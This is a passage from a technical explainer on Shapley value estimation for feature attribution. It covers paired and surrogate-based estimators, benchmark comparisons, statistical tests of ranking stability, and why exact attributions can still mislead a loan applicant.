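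For a regression, paired sampling means evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. For example, {1} and {2, 3} form a pair. The value of {1} gives an estimate of 4 for feature 1. The value of {2, 3} is 2, which leaves 10 of the 12 units for feature 1. The least-squares estimate is 7, the average of the two. In the pair {2} and {1, 3}, both coalitions give 2 for feature 2, so the remaining 3 units go to feature 3. These four intermediate coalitions are enough for an exact answer.

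*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* gives a general explanation. With Sᶜ for the complement of S, any value function splits into two parts:

- odd part: [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2
- even part: [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement. In the two-sum formula for φᵢ, a coalition and its complement have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the even part cancels and all its Shapley values are zero. When coalitions are paired with their complements, the regression fits the odd and even parts separately, so a poor fit to the even part no longer affects the estimate.

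Two-way interactions show why this helps. Let xᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise. The interaction xᵢxⱼ minus its value on the complement is

xᵢxⱼ − (1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ) = xᵢ + xⱼ − 1

which is additive. An additive regression therefore fits the odd part of any game that has only two-way interactions, and returns exact Shapley values once it has enough pairs. The 2025 paper *Shapley Values* had already proved this case for KernelSHAP.

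Paired sampling still leaves errors from three-way interactions. Suppose three features produce 6 units if all of them are present and nothing otherwise. The order 1, 2, 3 gives all 6 units to feature 3 and its reverse gives them all to feature 1, so the average is (3, 0, 3), while the Shapley values are (2, 2, 2). Pairing also halves the number of independent draws for the same budget, so it is not guaranteed to be more accurate than unpaired sampling. In the paper's experiments with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 evaluations, however, it was more accurate on every dataset.

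### Fitting a surrogate and correcting it

A more flexible model can capture interactions that an additive one misses. Witter and colleagues fit such a model, g, to the sampled coalitions and use the linearity of the Shapley value:

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

The surrogate g must be a model whose Shapley values a program can compute exactly, such as an ensemble of trees. MSR estimates the second term. Suppose the surrogate for the three-feature example is 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₁x₃, which underestimates the interaction. Its Shapley values are (6.5, 2, 2.5). The residual game v − g equals 1 if features 1 and 3 are both present and 0 otherwise, so its exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0, 0.5). Adding these to the surrogate's values gives (7, 2, 3). MSR only has to estimate Shapley values for the residual game, which ranges from 0 to 1, instead of the original game, which ranges from 0 to 12. The variance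 of the estimate depends on how closely g fits v.

Without the correction, the surrogate's misfit biases the estimate, and this bias may persist at any budget if the surrogate cannot represent v. Computing the correction on the coalitions used to train the surrogate makes the estimator consistent but leaves some bias. Trees fit their training points unusually well, so the residuals there are too small and the correction is too weak.

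Witter and colleagues remove this bias by cross-fitting. They divide the sampled coalitions into ten parts, train a surrogate on nine, and correct it with the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been used for correction, then average the ten results. They compared cross-fitting with the simpler version on 112 combinations of dataset and weighting scheme, including schemes other than Shapley's. With tree surrogates, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 of them. The simpler version's error was typically 1.8 times as large, but cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long. With a linear surrogate and Shapley weights, the correction on the training coalitions is exactly zero, so the simpler version is the same as LeverageSHAP.

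They also prove a bound for the cross-fit version. With k parts and a budget of at least k²d/(εδ) evaluations, the summed squared error is at most ε times a weighted measure of the surrogate's misfit, with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 10, d = 30, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound requires at least 30,000 evaluations. Their main comparison used 1,200 for 30 features, so the evidence for accuracy with 1,200 evaluations is experimental.

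PolySHAP keeps the regression but adds products of features, with up to three features per product in PolySHAP-3. The number of products grows quickly, and the computation needed to solve the regression grows with the square of that number. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces OddSHAP, which uses fewer terms. OddSHAP samples paired coalitions, fits boosted trees to them, and extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. It expresses these interactions with functions that equal +1 or −1 depending on whether S contains an even or odd number of the features in a group. Such a function is odd only if the group has an odd number of features, so OddSHAP drops the even-sized groups. It then runs a regression with one term for every ten evaluations. With fewer than 10d evaluations, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

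### Estimators that accept some bias

Chen and colleagues classified 24 algorithms by whether they have bias and whether they have variance. A selection of these algorithms shows that the two properties are independent.

| Algorithm | Free of bias | Free of variance |
|---|---|---|
| IME, which samples arrival orders | yes | no |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | yes | yes |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | no | yes |
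| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks | no | yes |
| FastSHAP, an amortised explainer | no | no |

Some methods can trade bias against variance. To estimate the Shapley value of feature i, multilinear extension sampling picks a probability q, includes each of the other features with that probability, and measures the change from adding feature i. Drawing q at random from 0 to 1 gives unbiased estimates. Chen and colleagues found that a regular grid of q values usually converges faster but can have more bias when few subsets are sampled.

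*Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) introduces SHEAR, a biased estimator that needs fewer model evaluations. SHEAR uses the gradients of a neural network to find the features that interact most strongly with feature i, then enumerates only the subsets of those features. With N evaluations per feature, it can use log₂(N/2) partner features. Leaving out the other features causes an error, and the paper derives an upper bound on it that grows with the strength of the omitted interactions and with the distance of the inputs from their reference values. To reduce this error, SHEAR adds random sets of the omitted features in complementary pairs.

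In the three-feature example, N = 4 allows one partner. SHEAR would pick feature 3 as the partner of feature 1, average the contributions 4 and 10, and return the exact value of 7. But N is the budget for one feature, so three features need 12 evaluations unless the program reuses results for repeated coalitions. Full enumeration takes only eight. Wang and colleagues compared SHEAR with five other methods on three datasets and report that it was consistently better at both approximating the exact values and ranking the features. They set absent features to their means, so their exact values are baseline Shapley values.

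### Error and rank metrics

Testers have several ways of turning d individual errors into one score:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is Σ(φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)²/d.
- Relative squared error is Σ(φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)²/Σφᵢ².
- Absolute error is Σ|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ|, which some authors divide by d.
- Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σrᵢ²/[d(d² − 1)] when there are no ties, where rᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.
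- Top-k recall is the fraction of the reference's top-k set that also appears in the estimate's top-k set.

These scores can rank two estimates differently. Both estimates below add up to 12, as efficiency requires, and the reference is (7, 2, 3).

| | (7, 2.6, 2.4) | (5, 2.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.24 | 2.17 |
| Relative squared error | 0.012 | 0.105 |
| Absolute error | 1.2 | 4 |
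| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-1 recall | 1 | 1 |
| Top-2 recall | 0.5 | 1 |

The estimate (7, 2.6, 2.4) has about a ninth of the squared error of (5, 2.5, 4.5), but it wrongly ranks feature 2 above feature 3. The two features are only 1 unit apart in the reference, so errors of just over 0.5 in opposite directions are enough to swap them. The second estimate has the right order. The first is better for telling an applicant how many percentage points each feature added to a risk score, and the second is better for listing the two main reasons.

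Squared and absolute error can also rank estimators differently. One feature off by 3 adds 9 to the squared error and 3 to the absolute error. Nine features each off by 0.5 add a total of 2.25 to the squared error and 4.5 to the absolute error. Squared error therefore favours methods that avoid large misses on single features.

MSE is in squared units of the model's output, so an average of it over a house-price model and a model that outputs probabilities is not meaningful. Relative squared error has no units, but it becomes unstable when all the reference values are close to zero. This happens when a prediction is close to the baseline and has no large attributions that cancel out.

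### The Regression MSR benchmark

Witter and colleagues used eight datasets. For the four with fewer than 30 features, they trained neural networks and enumerated all coalitions. For the other four, they trained random forests, for which they had an exact algorithm. Absent features took their values from one baseline row. The budgets ranged from 10 to 640 evaluations per feature, and the scores summarise at least ten runs. They reran the main comparisons for the revised version of the paper, which gives the following mean relative squared errors, in millionths, at 40 evaluations per feature. Tree MSR is the cross-fit version with tree surrogates.

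| Dataset | Permutation | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,260 | 1,570 | 543 | 17 |
| Forest Fires | 233 | 70 | 79 | 29 |
| Real Estate | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Bike Sharing | 5,870 | 2,810 | 1,910 | 620 |
| Breast Cancer | 1,070 | 2,300 | 973 | 314 |
| Independent (synthetic) | 274 | 150 | 79 | 71 |
| NHANES | 27 | 13 | 9.3 | 0.033 |
| Communities | 103 | 92 | 65 | 26 |
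| Mean | 1,480 | 876 | 457 | 135 |

Tree MSR had the lowest error on every dataset except Real Estate. Averaged across datasets, its error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. The factor of 3.4 mostly reflects two datasets, Bike Sharing and Breast Cancer, which account for almost four fifths of LeverageSHAP's mean error. On individual datasets, Tree MSR's error was between 1.1 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, on the synthetic data, and about 280 times lower, on NHANES, a health survey.

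The results give little sign that a tree surrogate has an unfair advantage when the model being explained is a forest. Averaged over the four neural-network datasets, Tree MSR's error was 3.8 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, compared with 2.7 times lower on the four forests. However, the neural networks all had fewer than 30 features, so the comparison does not cover networks with more.

### The OddSHAP benchmark

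The benchmark in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* also has eight value functions. One comes from DistilBERT, a language model that classifies film reviews, and one from a vision transformer (ViT) that classifies images. The other six come from boosted trees, with 50 background rows supplying values for the absent features. The reference values came from enumeration for the two neural networks and from interventional TreeSHAP for the trees. Each test explained 30 randomly chosen predictions, with budgets of up to 20,000 evaluations. The table gives the MSE in millionths at a budget of roughly 100 evaluations per feature. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed, balanced selection of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero.

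| Game (features) | Budget | Permutation | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP-3 | Regression MSR | FFD-RD | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (14) | 1,440 | 620 | 77 | 80 | 31 | 1,600 | 46 |
| Estate (15) | 1,722 | 5,300 | 340 | 0.32 | 13 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| ViT (16) | 1,705 | 120 | 35 | 38 | 10 | 530 | 13 |
| Cancer (30) | 2,281 | 110 | 32 | 40 | 300 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| IL60, synthetic (60) | 5,521 | 130 | 26 | – | 9.7 | – | 1.6 |
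| CG60, synthetic (60) | 5,521 | 140 | 25 | – | 76 | – | 6.2 |
| NHANES (79) | 5,864 | 3,500 | 620 | – | 240 | – | 58 |
| Crime (101) | 11,126 | 2,700,000 | 750,000 | – | 560,000 | – | 130,000 |
| Average rank | | 5.62 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 5.75 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP has the best average rank, 1.50. It ranked first on the four largest games and second on the others, where the top methods were Regression MSR (DistilBERT and ViT), PolySHAP-3 (Estate) and FFD-RD (Cancer). Regression MSR has an average rank of 2.62 but did badly on Cancer, where its error was more than nine times LeverageSHAP's and nearly three times that of permutation sampling.

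PolySHAP-3 and LeverageSHAP tie with an average rank of 3.25, but PolySHAP-3's average covers only the four smallest games, the only ones for which it has results. LeverageSHAP had the lower error on three of these four. Average ranks also ignore the size of the differences in error, so OddSHAP's narrow defeat on ViT counts as much as its wide one on Cancer.

Which estimator ranks better can also depend on whether errors are summarised by the mean or the median. On Crime, Regression MSR has a lower mean error than LeverageSHAP (0.56 versus 0.75) but a higher median over the 30 predictions (0.36 versus 0.27). A few predictions with very large errors raise LeverageSHAP's mean above the third quartile of its errors. On ViT, OddSHAP has a slightly lower median error than Regression MSR but a higher mean.

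Witter helped develop LeverageSHAP, PolySHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP, so both benchmarks come from people who developed some of the competing methods. The code for both is public, so others can check the rankings on different models.

### Why the winner changes

With a small budget, a flexible surrogate has too few coalitions to learn from. Witter and colleagues found that Tree MSR did worse than KernelSHAP at low budgets and generally better than LeverageSHAP at high ones. When the value function came from a forest or a neural network, tree surrogates kept improving with more data, but a linear surrogate soon stopped because it cannot represent interactions. OddSHAP does not improve on its own trees until the budget exceeds 10 evaluations per feature.

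Adding interaction terms also reduces error only up to a point. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 terms, OddSHAP's error was at least 6 times lower than that of the same regression without interactions, and 62 times lower on the Cancer dataset. With about 5,000 terms, OddSHAP had only about two evaluations per term and started to fit noise.

More features allow more possible interactions. PolySHAP-3 has 364 possible three-way terms for 14 features, 4,060 for 30 and 34,220 for 60. On Cancer, it had more terms than evaluations and did slightly worse than LeverageSHAP. The same budget per feature also covers a much smaller share of the coalitions when there are more features. At about 100 evaluations per feature, the DistilBERT test sampled 9% of all coalitions, while the Cancer test sampled about two in a million.

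The effect of interactions is clearest with FFD-RD, which assumes that interactions of five or more features are zero. This is nearly true of the boosted trees, and FFD-RD had the lowest error of any estimator on Cancer. On DistilBERT, however, its error was more than twice that of permutation sampling. An analysis of the value functions with 100,000 evaluations confirmed that the two neural networks had substantial high-order interactions and the trees had almost none. A benchmark made up mainly of tree models would therefore rank FFD-RD highly, even though it works badly on neural networks.

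The two benchmarks' results differ even on the same breast cancer data, which has 30 features. Tree MSR's error was a third of LeverageSHAP's in one benchmark, while Regression MSR's error was nine times LeverageSHAP's in the other. The benchmarks differed in the model explained (a random forest and boosted trees), the number of background rows (one and 50), the surrogate software (XGBoost and LightGBM) and the budget (1,200 and 2,281). Averaging over 50 rows may have made the value function smoother and closer to additive, which would help LeverageSHAP, but neither paper isolates the cause.

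### Equal budgets and running time

Comparing estimators at the same budget makes sense when evaluating v takes most of the computing time. In data valuation, for example, each evaluation may involve retraining a model. A budget also doesn't depend on the computer or on how well the code is optimised. A fair comparison has to count everything the method evaluates. SHEAR uses N evaluations per feature, so explaining all d features takes N × d evaluations, plus the passes that compute gradients, whereas KernelSHAP uses each evaluation for all the features.

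When v is quick to evaluate, the estimator's own calculations can take longer than the evaluations. The number of terms in OddSHAP's regression grows with the budget, so the computation needed to solve it grows roughly with the cube of the budget. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 evaluations multiplies this computation by about 64. On the laptop used for the benchmark, at budgets above 10,000, the regression took nearly all of the time OddSHAP spent on calculations other than evaluating v.

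To see whether this changes the ranking, the benchmark also compared error with total running time, for simulated evaluation times of 0.001 to 1 second. At 1 second each, 10,000 evaluations in sequence take almost three hours, so the estimator's own computation hardly matters, and the results looked almost the same as with equal numbers of evaluations. OddSHAP kept its lead even at 0.001 seconds. With even faster value functions, a fast method such as LeverageSHAP could use the time saved for more evaluations. If its error falls in inverse proportion to the number of evaluations, it would need 4 to 16 times as many to match OddSHAP on the five games with 30 or more features.

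Equal evaluation budgets can also require different amounts of computation. An evaluation in the Regression MSR benchmark was a single model call, but each evaluation in the OddSHAP benchmark's tree games used 50 background rows, so the 11,126 evaluations for one Crime prediction correspond to 556,300 model outputs.

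## Testing whether repeated runs agree

Two runs of an explanation may disagree for several reasons, so a disagreement is hard to interpret unless the tester changes one thing at a time.

| What the tester varies | What stays fixed | Measure | Is a change a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Model, input, background rows, budget | Standard deviation of each attribution; share of runs that swap two features | Yes, because the exact value doesn't depend on the seed |
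| Background rows | Model, input, sampled coalitions | The same measures, over random samples of equal size | Yes, if the rows stand for a larger population; no, if the user chose a new comparison group |
| Assumed data distribution | Model, input, exact calculation | Range from the lowest to the highest Shapley value | No, but it shows how far the answer depends on an assumption |
| Trained model | Input, training method | Average overlap between top-k sets | No, if the explanation is about one model; yes, if people read it as a fact about the data |
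| Input | Model, seed, background rows | Change in attributions, next to the change in output | Only if the exact values would not change as much |
| Sampled answers of a language model | Prompt, sampled coalitions | Variance over repeated calls | Yes, if the explanation is about the average answer |

If a program draws the background rows and the coalitions with the same seed, the tester can separate their effects with a crossed design, drawing B background samples and running R seeds on each. The average variance among runs that share a background, W, measures the effect of the seed. The variance of the B averages, minus W/R, measures the effect of the background. If W is 0.09, R is 9 and the averages have a variance of 0.05, the background accounts for a variance of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The standard deviations are then 0.3 for the seed and 0.2 for the background, and sampling more coalitions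 would reduce only the seed's.

### How often two features swap places

The exact values in the three-feature example are (7, 2, 3). Permutation sampling estimates them by averaging over r random arrival orders. Let K be the number of orders in which feature 1 arrives before feature 3. Feature 1 adds 4 in those orders and 10 in the others, while feature 3 adds 6 and 0, so the estimates are

φ̂₁ = 10 − 6K/r, φ̂₂ = 2, φ̂₃ = 6K/r

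K has the same distribution as the number of heads in r fair coin tosses. Feature 3 overtakes feature 1 if K is more than 5r/6. With 10 orders, K must be 9 or 10, which has a probability of 11/1,024, or 1.1%. Feature 3 drops below feature 2 if K is less than r/3. With 10 orders, K must be 3 or less, which has a probability of 176/1,024, or 17.2%.

The size of the gap between two features, relative to its standard error, explains most of the difference. Features 1 and 3 are 4 units apart, and the standard error of their difference is 6/√10 = 1.90, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors. Features 2 and 3 are 1 unit apart with a standard error of 3/√10 = 0.95, so the gap is 1.05 standard errors. The normal approximation gives error rates of 1.8% and 14.6%, but these are slightly off because the approximation is rough with only ten orders.

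The same approximation gives the number of orders needed for a target error rate. For a 5% error rate, the gap must be 1.645 standard errors, so r = (1.645 × 3/1)² = 24.4. With 25 orders, the exact probability of swapping features 2 and 3 is 5.4%. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of orders needed.

An auditor who doesn't know the exact values can observe how often pairs of runs disagree, but not the error rate p. Two independent runs rank the two features differently with probability 2p(1 − p). For features 2 and 3 with 10 orders, this probability is 28%.

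### Testing a ranking from a single run

A single run often contains enough information to judge its own ranking, because the spread of the sampled contributions gives a standard error for each attribution. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, turn this into a hypothesis test. Suppose feature i has the highest estimate and feature j is its closest rival. With σᵢ and σⱼ for their standard errors, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the usual case comes down to

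z = (φ̂ᵢ − φ̂ⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), p-value = 2[1 − Φ(z)]

The factor of 2 is needed because the tester picks the leader after seeing the estimates. Even if two features had equal Shapley values, one would get a higher estimate, and a one-sided test of that feature would find a false difference twice as often as intended. When several other features are close to the leader, the general formula also accounts for the leader's estimate being higher than all of theirs.

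Suppose a run estimates the Shapley values of features 2 and 3 as exactly 2 and 3. With 10 samples, z is 1.05 and the p-value is 0.29, so the order remains uncertain. With 25 samples, z is 1.67 and the p-value is 0.096, which is just significant at α = 0.1.

To check a full ranking, the procedure compares the top feature with every feature below it and uses the largest p-value. If the result is significant, it does the same for the next feature, and it stops at the first failure. To check a top-k set, with k chosen in advance, it compares each of the k leading features with each feature outside the set. The procedure doesn't need to divide α by the number of comparisons, because it can put the wrong feature first only by making a mistake about the feature that really has the highest value, and the probability of that is at most α however many features there are.

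The tests assume that the estimates are unbiased, normally distributed and independent of each other, with known variances. In practice, the variances are also estimated. Independence holds if each feature has its own sample of coalitions, as in the Shapley Sampling method that Goldwasser and Hooker use, but it fails for KernelSHAP, which fits all the attributions to the same coalitions. Goldwasser and Hooker describe the resulting correlation as mild, but it can be strong when features share arrival orders. In the three-feature example, every order that gives feature 1 a smaller contribution gives feature 3 a larger one. With 10 separate orders for each feature, the two would swap places in 0.13% of runs, compared with 1.1% for shared orders. A test that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the chance of a swap between these two features.

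Goldwasser and Hooker checked the error rates on five datasets. For one of them, a census dataset called Adult with 32,561 people and 12 features, they trained a neural network to predict income. They picked 30 inputs at random, explained each one 50 times, and treated the most common ranking as the truth. For each input, they counted the runs in which the procedure had approved a wrong ranking or set. At α = 0.1, the highest error rate among the 30 inputs was 6% for rankings and 4% for top-5 sets with Shapley Sampling, and 4% for rankings and 6% for top-5 sets with KernelSHAP.

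These rates suggest that the tests are cautious. If 30 inputs each had a true error rate of 10%, each would have an almost 40% chance of showing more than five errors in 50 runs, so the highest observed rate would almost certainly exceed 10%. The observed rates are low partly because a run in which the procedure approves nothing counts as free of error. This happens often. On the German Credit data, with 20 features and α = 0.05, the procedure couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. At α = 0.2, it typically confirmed two ranks.

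### Sampling until the ranking is settled

Drawing more samples and retesting until the test passes raises the false positive rate, because every extra test is another chance for a random fluctuation to look significant. If the estimates are normally distributed, testing five times at equal intervals at the 5% level raises the probability of a false positive to about 14%. With no limit on the number of tests, two features with equal Shapley values would eventually pass. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms that address this problem.

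SPRT-SHAP keeps all the samples but demands stronger evidence. It uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from 1945, which compares how likely the data are if the features differ with how likely they are if they don't. The algorithm adds a batch of samples to KernelSHAP, computes this ratio T for each pair, and stops when all the ratios it needs are at least (1 − β)/α, where β is the accepted probability of missing a real difference. For two features, their formula simplifies to

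T = exp(z²/2) / [2Φ(z)]

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, T has to reach 8, which requires a z of about 2.35 instead of 1.645. If the observed gap between features 2 and 3 stays at 1 and the variance per sample stays at 9, this takes about 50 samples instead of 25.

StableSHAP keeps the ordinary test but discards data. When a pair of features fails, it throws away the samples for those two, draws new ones and tests again. It estimates the number of new samples each feature needs as

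n′ = [z* / (φ̂ᵢ − φ̂ⱼ)]² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)

where sᵢ² is the variance of a single sampled contribution for feature i, and z* is 1.645 for α = 0.1. For features 2 and 3, this is 1.645² × 9 = 24.4, the same number as in the ranking calculation. For features 1 and 3 it is 1.645²/16 × 18, or about 3. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin of about 10%. This approach suits Shapley Sampling, which estimates each feature separately. KernelSHAP would have to discard its whole sample every time a pair failed.

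Neither algorithm gives a strict guarantee if it can keep sampling indefinitely. Wald's guarantee holds for a difference specified in advance, but SPRT-SHAP uses the observed gap instead. For two features, the rule then becomes a fixed threshold of 2.35 standard errors, which the observed gap between two equal features would eventually cross. If the gap is checked ten times at equal intervals, the error rate is still below 10%. StableSHAP draws new samples for each test, which makes each test valid on its own, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. Three such tests of two equal features at α = 0.1 have a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of finding at least one false difference. The sample limit reduces this risk, because the algorithm requests many samples when the observed gap is small and soon uses up its budget.

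The experiments on Adult used the same design of 30 inputs and 50 repetitions. At α = 0.1, StableSHAP's highest error rate was 8% for the order of the top two features and 6% for the order of the top five. SPRT-SHAP made no errors on the top two but did not confirm the order of the top five within its budget. It did confirm which features were in the top five, also without errors. For one Adult input, StableSHAP used only the initial 100 samples on marital status, which led by a wide margin, and used more on features whose rank was in doubt. With the same total budget, it generally misranked fewer features than Shapley Sampling with the same number of samples for every feature.

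### Background rows and the assumed distribution

Users with only one background sample can still examine how much a Shapley value would change under other plausible distributions. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) expresses this change as an interval from the lowest to the highest Shapley value over a range of distributions.

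One of their examples has three yes/no features, x, y and z. The model accepts an applicant with at most one "yes" and rejects everyone else. Consider an applicant with three "no" values. If the features are independent and the proportions of "yes" in the population are pₓ, p_y and p_z, the Shapley value of z is

φ_z = p_z (3pₓ + 3p_y − 4pₓp_y) / 6

Let pₓ and p_y both be 1/2. If p_z is 3/4, the attributions are 0.25 for z and 0.19 for each of x and y. If p_z is 1/4, they are 0.08 for z and 0.15 for each of the others, so z moves from first place to last. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, but a "no" on z is more informative when most people in the population have a "yes".

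The formula is linear in each proportion separately, so its minimum and maximum over a box of possible proportions lie at corners of the box. The interval is easy to find for a few features, but d features give 2^d corners. Deciding whether a Shapley value can exceed a given threshold somewhere in the box is NP-complete even for decision trees, although computing their exact Shapley values for one fixed set of proportions takes only polynomial time.

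Cifuentes and colleagues tried the method on the California Housing data, which has 20,640 rows and eight features. They made every feature binary, trained a decision tree and explained its predictions for 20 randomly chosen rows. They set the range for each proportion to the median estimate from five samples, plus or minus one standard deviation. When each sample contained 12.8% of the data, about 2,600 rows, the complete feature ranking still depended on the distribution for 10 of the 20 explained rows. With 6.4%, even the ranking of the top three features depended on it for four of them.

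Two features' intervals can overlap even when their order never changes. In one case with samples of about 80 rows (0.4% of the data), the interval for housing age overlapped with those for longitude, latitude and population. Yet housing age ranked above all three at every corner, because a change in the distribution that lowered its value also affected the others. The order of median income and distance from the ocean did change, at 4 of the 256 corners. To check a ranking, a tester should therefore compute the range of the difference between the two features' values. These ranges also depend on the assumption that features are independent, and the probability that a box one standard deviation wide in each direction contains the truth is unknown.

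Changing the value function is a larger step than changing the proportions. *φ-test* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the top five features for neural networks under marginal and conditional Shapley values. The two lists shared 2.6 features on average for air-quality data, and 3.5 for data on concrete strength and on energy use in buildings.

### Retrained models

Developers often retrain a model on new data or with a new seed. To measure how much this changes the important features, Kim and colleagues repeated the whole process, from training to feature selection, on random splits of the data. They then averaged the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of top-5 sets. For two sets A and B this is

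J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

so two lists of five that share four features score 4/6 = 0.67, and lists that share three score 3/7 = 0.43. On the air-quality data, ranking features by average absolute attribution gave a score of 0.88 for boosted trees but 0.54 for a neural network, which is equivalent to sharing about 3.5 of the five features.

The neural network's score may overstate the effect of retraining, because part of the variation may come from the coalitions KernelSHAP sampled. The boosted trees' scores don't include this sampling variation, since TreeSHAP computed their Shapley values exactly. Repeating KernelSHAP on one trained network would show how much variation comes from sampling alone.

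Exact Shapley values can also change when a model is refit, because the new model may use different features to predict equally well. A bank explaining a decision needs only the values from the model that made it, but a researcher who wants to know which pollutants matter has weak evidence if the list changes with every refit. Changing the type of model is a stricter test. The top-5 feature sets from boosted trees and the neural network had agreement scores of 0.67 on the concrete data and 0.43 on the energy data.

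### Small changes to the input

People with nearly identical applications would expect similar explanations, but efficiency requires attributions to change when the output does. Some testers score stability as the change in attributions divided by the change in the input, which can penalize correct explanations. In the three-feature model, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 12 to 13 and changes the exact attributions from (7, 2, 3) to (7.7, 2, 3.3). With decision trees, a tiny change can move an input across a split, making the output and attributions jump together. The explanation is correct even if the jump is a defect in the model.

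A useful test changes the input by no more than its measurement error and reuses the same seed so that sampling noise largely cancels. With 100 independent orders for each input, the estimated change in feature 1's attribution has a standard error of 0.45, which is large compared with the true change of 0.7. If both inputs use the same 100 orders, the standard error falls to 0.03.

### Models that sample their answers

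A language model that samples its answers can give different outputs for the same prompt. The value function should then average over this randomness, for example by using the probability that the model answers "yes" when given only the words in S. Each call returns a single yes or no, which has a variance τ² of at most 0.25 when coded as 1 or 0.

A marginal contribution is the difference between two such calls, so the noise can add as much as 2τ² = 0.5 to its variance. Even a word with no interactions may need 200 arrival orders to reach a standard error of √(0.5/200) = 0.05. For a fixed number of calls, sampling new orders is better than repeating calls on old ones, since new orders also average out the interactions. The empty and full coalitions are exceptions because, if the program evaluates them once and reuses the result for every order, their noise never averages out. They need many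 calls of their own.

To measure how much variation comes from the model's answers, a tester can fix the coalitions and repeat only the model calls. Setting the model to always pick its most likely word removes most of this variation but also changes v, so the explanation is about a different way of running the model. If the provider makes probabilities available, the tester can instead explain the probability that the model assigns to one particular answer, which doesn't require sampling.

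### Stable results that mislead

Kim and colleagues found very stable feature rankings on a bike-rental dataset. They trained a random forest and ranked its features by average absolute attribution, using samples of 50, 100 and 300 rows. The top-five sets overlapped by 97% to 100% with those from a ranking based on up to 600 rows, and the rank correlation was at least 0.99. To build a summary they call a φ-table, they then fitted a linear regression to the forest's output using only the top five features. The regression explained 45% of the variance in the output, compared with 98% on data from a power plant, where the rankings were about equally stable.

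The ranking for bike rentals can still be right despite the low figure, because a feature can have a large nonlinear effect. If a model's output is X + 3(X² − 1), and X has a standard normal distribution, a straight line explains only 1/19 of the output's variance, even though X is the only feature and so always ranks first. A stable ranking shows that 50 rows were enough to find the important features, but not that a statement such as "higher values increase the prediction" describes the model well.

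A stable method can also choose poor features. On a kinematics dataset with eight features, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested chose the same five every time. A linear model using those five kept at most 7.7% of the performance of the original neural network or boosted trees. Choosing the five features with the largest average attributions was just as stable and kept 42% to 48%.

With a biased estimator, attributions can be stable and wrong. Suppose a programming error makes feature 1 arrive before feature 3 in 90% of the sampled orders instead of half. The average estimates for the three-feature example become (4.6, 2, 5.4) instead of (7, 2, 3). With 100 orders, the standard error for feature 1 is 0.18, compared with 0.3 for the correct program, so the faulty program would do better on a test of agreement between runs. About 98% of its runs wrongly rank feature 3 above feature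 1, and sampling more orders would bring this closer to 100%. In a typical run, the gap is 2.2 standard errors, which is enough to pass a ranking test at α = 0.1 because the test assumes unbiased estimates.

A method without randomness gives the same result whatever the seed, so agreement between its runs is not evidence of accuracy. Path-dependent TreeSHAP, for example, returns the same numbers each time, even where they depend on which feature the tree happened to split on first. Goldwasser and Hooker could treat the most common ranking in their experiments as the true one because their estimators had little or no bias. When a method's bias is unknown, the tester needs a reference value to compare against, at least for a few inputs.

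## What exact Shapley values can and cannot tell a user

People can draw false conclusions even from exact Shapley values. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the three-feature model, f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₃, and approves anyone who scores at least 7. An applicant with input (1, 1, 1) scores 12 and gets the loan. The exact attributions are 7, 2 and 3. Feature 3 is a guarantor who may withdraw, and the applicant wants to know whether the lender would still approve the loan. Subtracting feature 3's attribution from the score gives 12 − 3 = 9, which is above the threshold. But the model gives (1, 1, 0) a score of 6, so the lender would reject the application.

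### Why subtraction fails

The attribution of 3 is a weighted average over the coalitions that feature 3 could join.

| Features already present | Weight | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 6 |

Feature 3 adds either 0 or 6 to a coalition, never 3. The applicant's question concerns only the last row, because features 1 and 2 remain if the guarantor withdraws. Subtraction does work for feature 2, because that feature adds 2 to every coalition.

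A rejected applicant can make the opposite mistake and conclude from a zero attribution that a guarantor wouldn't help. The input (1, 1, 0) scores 6 and has exact attributions of 4, 2 and 0. Feature 3 gets zero because its value equals the baseline, so replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. But raising x₃ from 0 to 1/6 would bring the score to 7.

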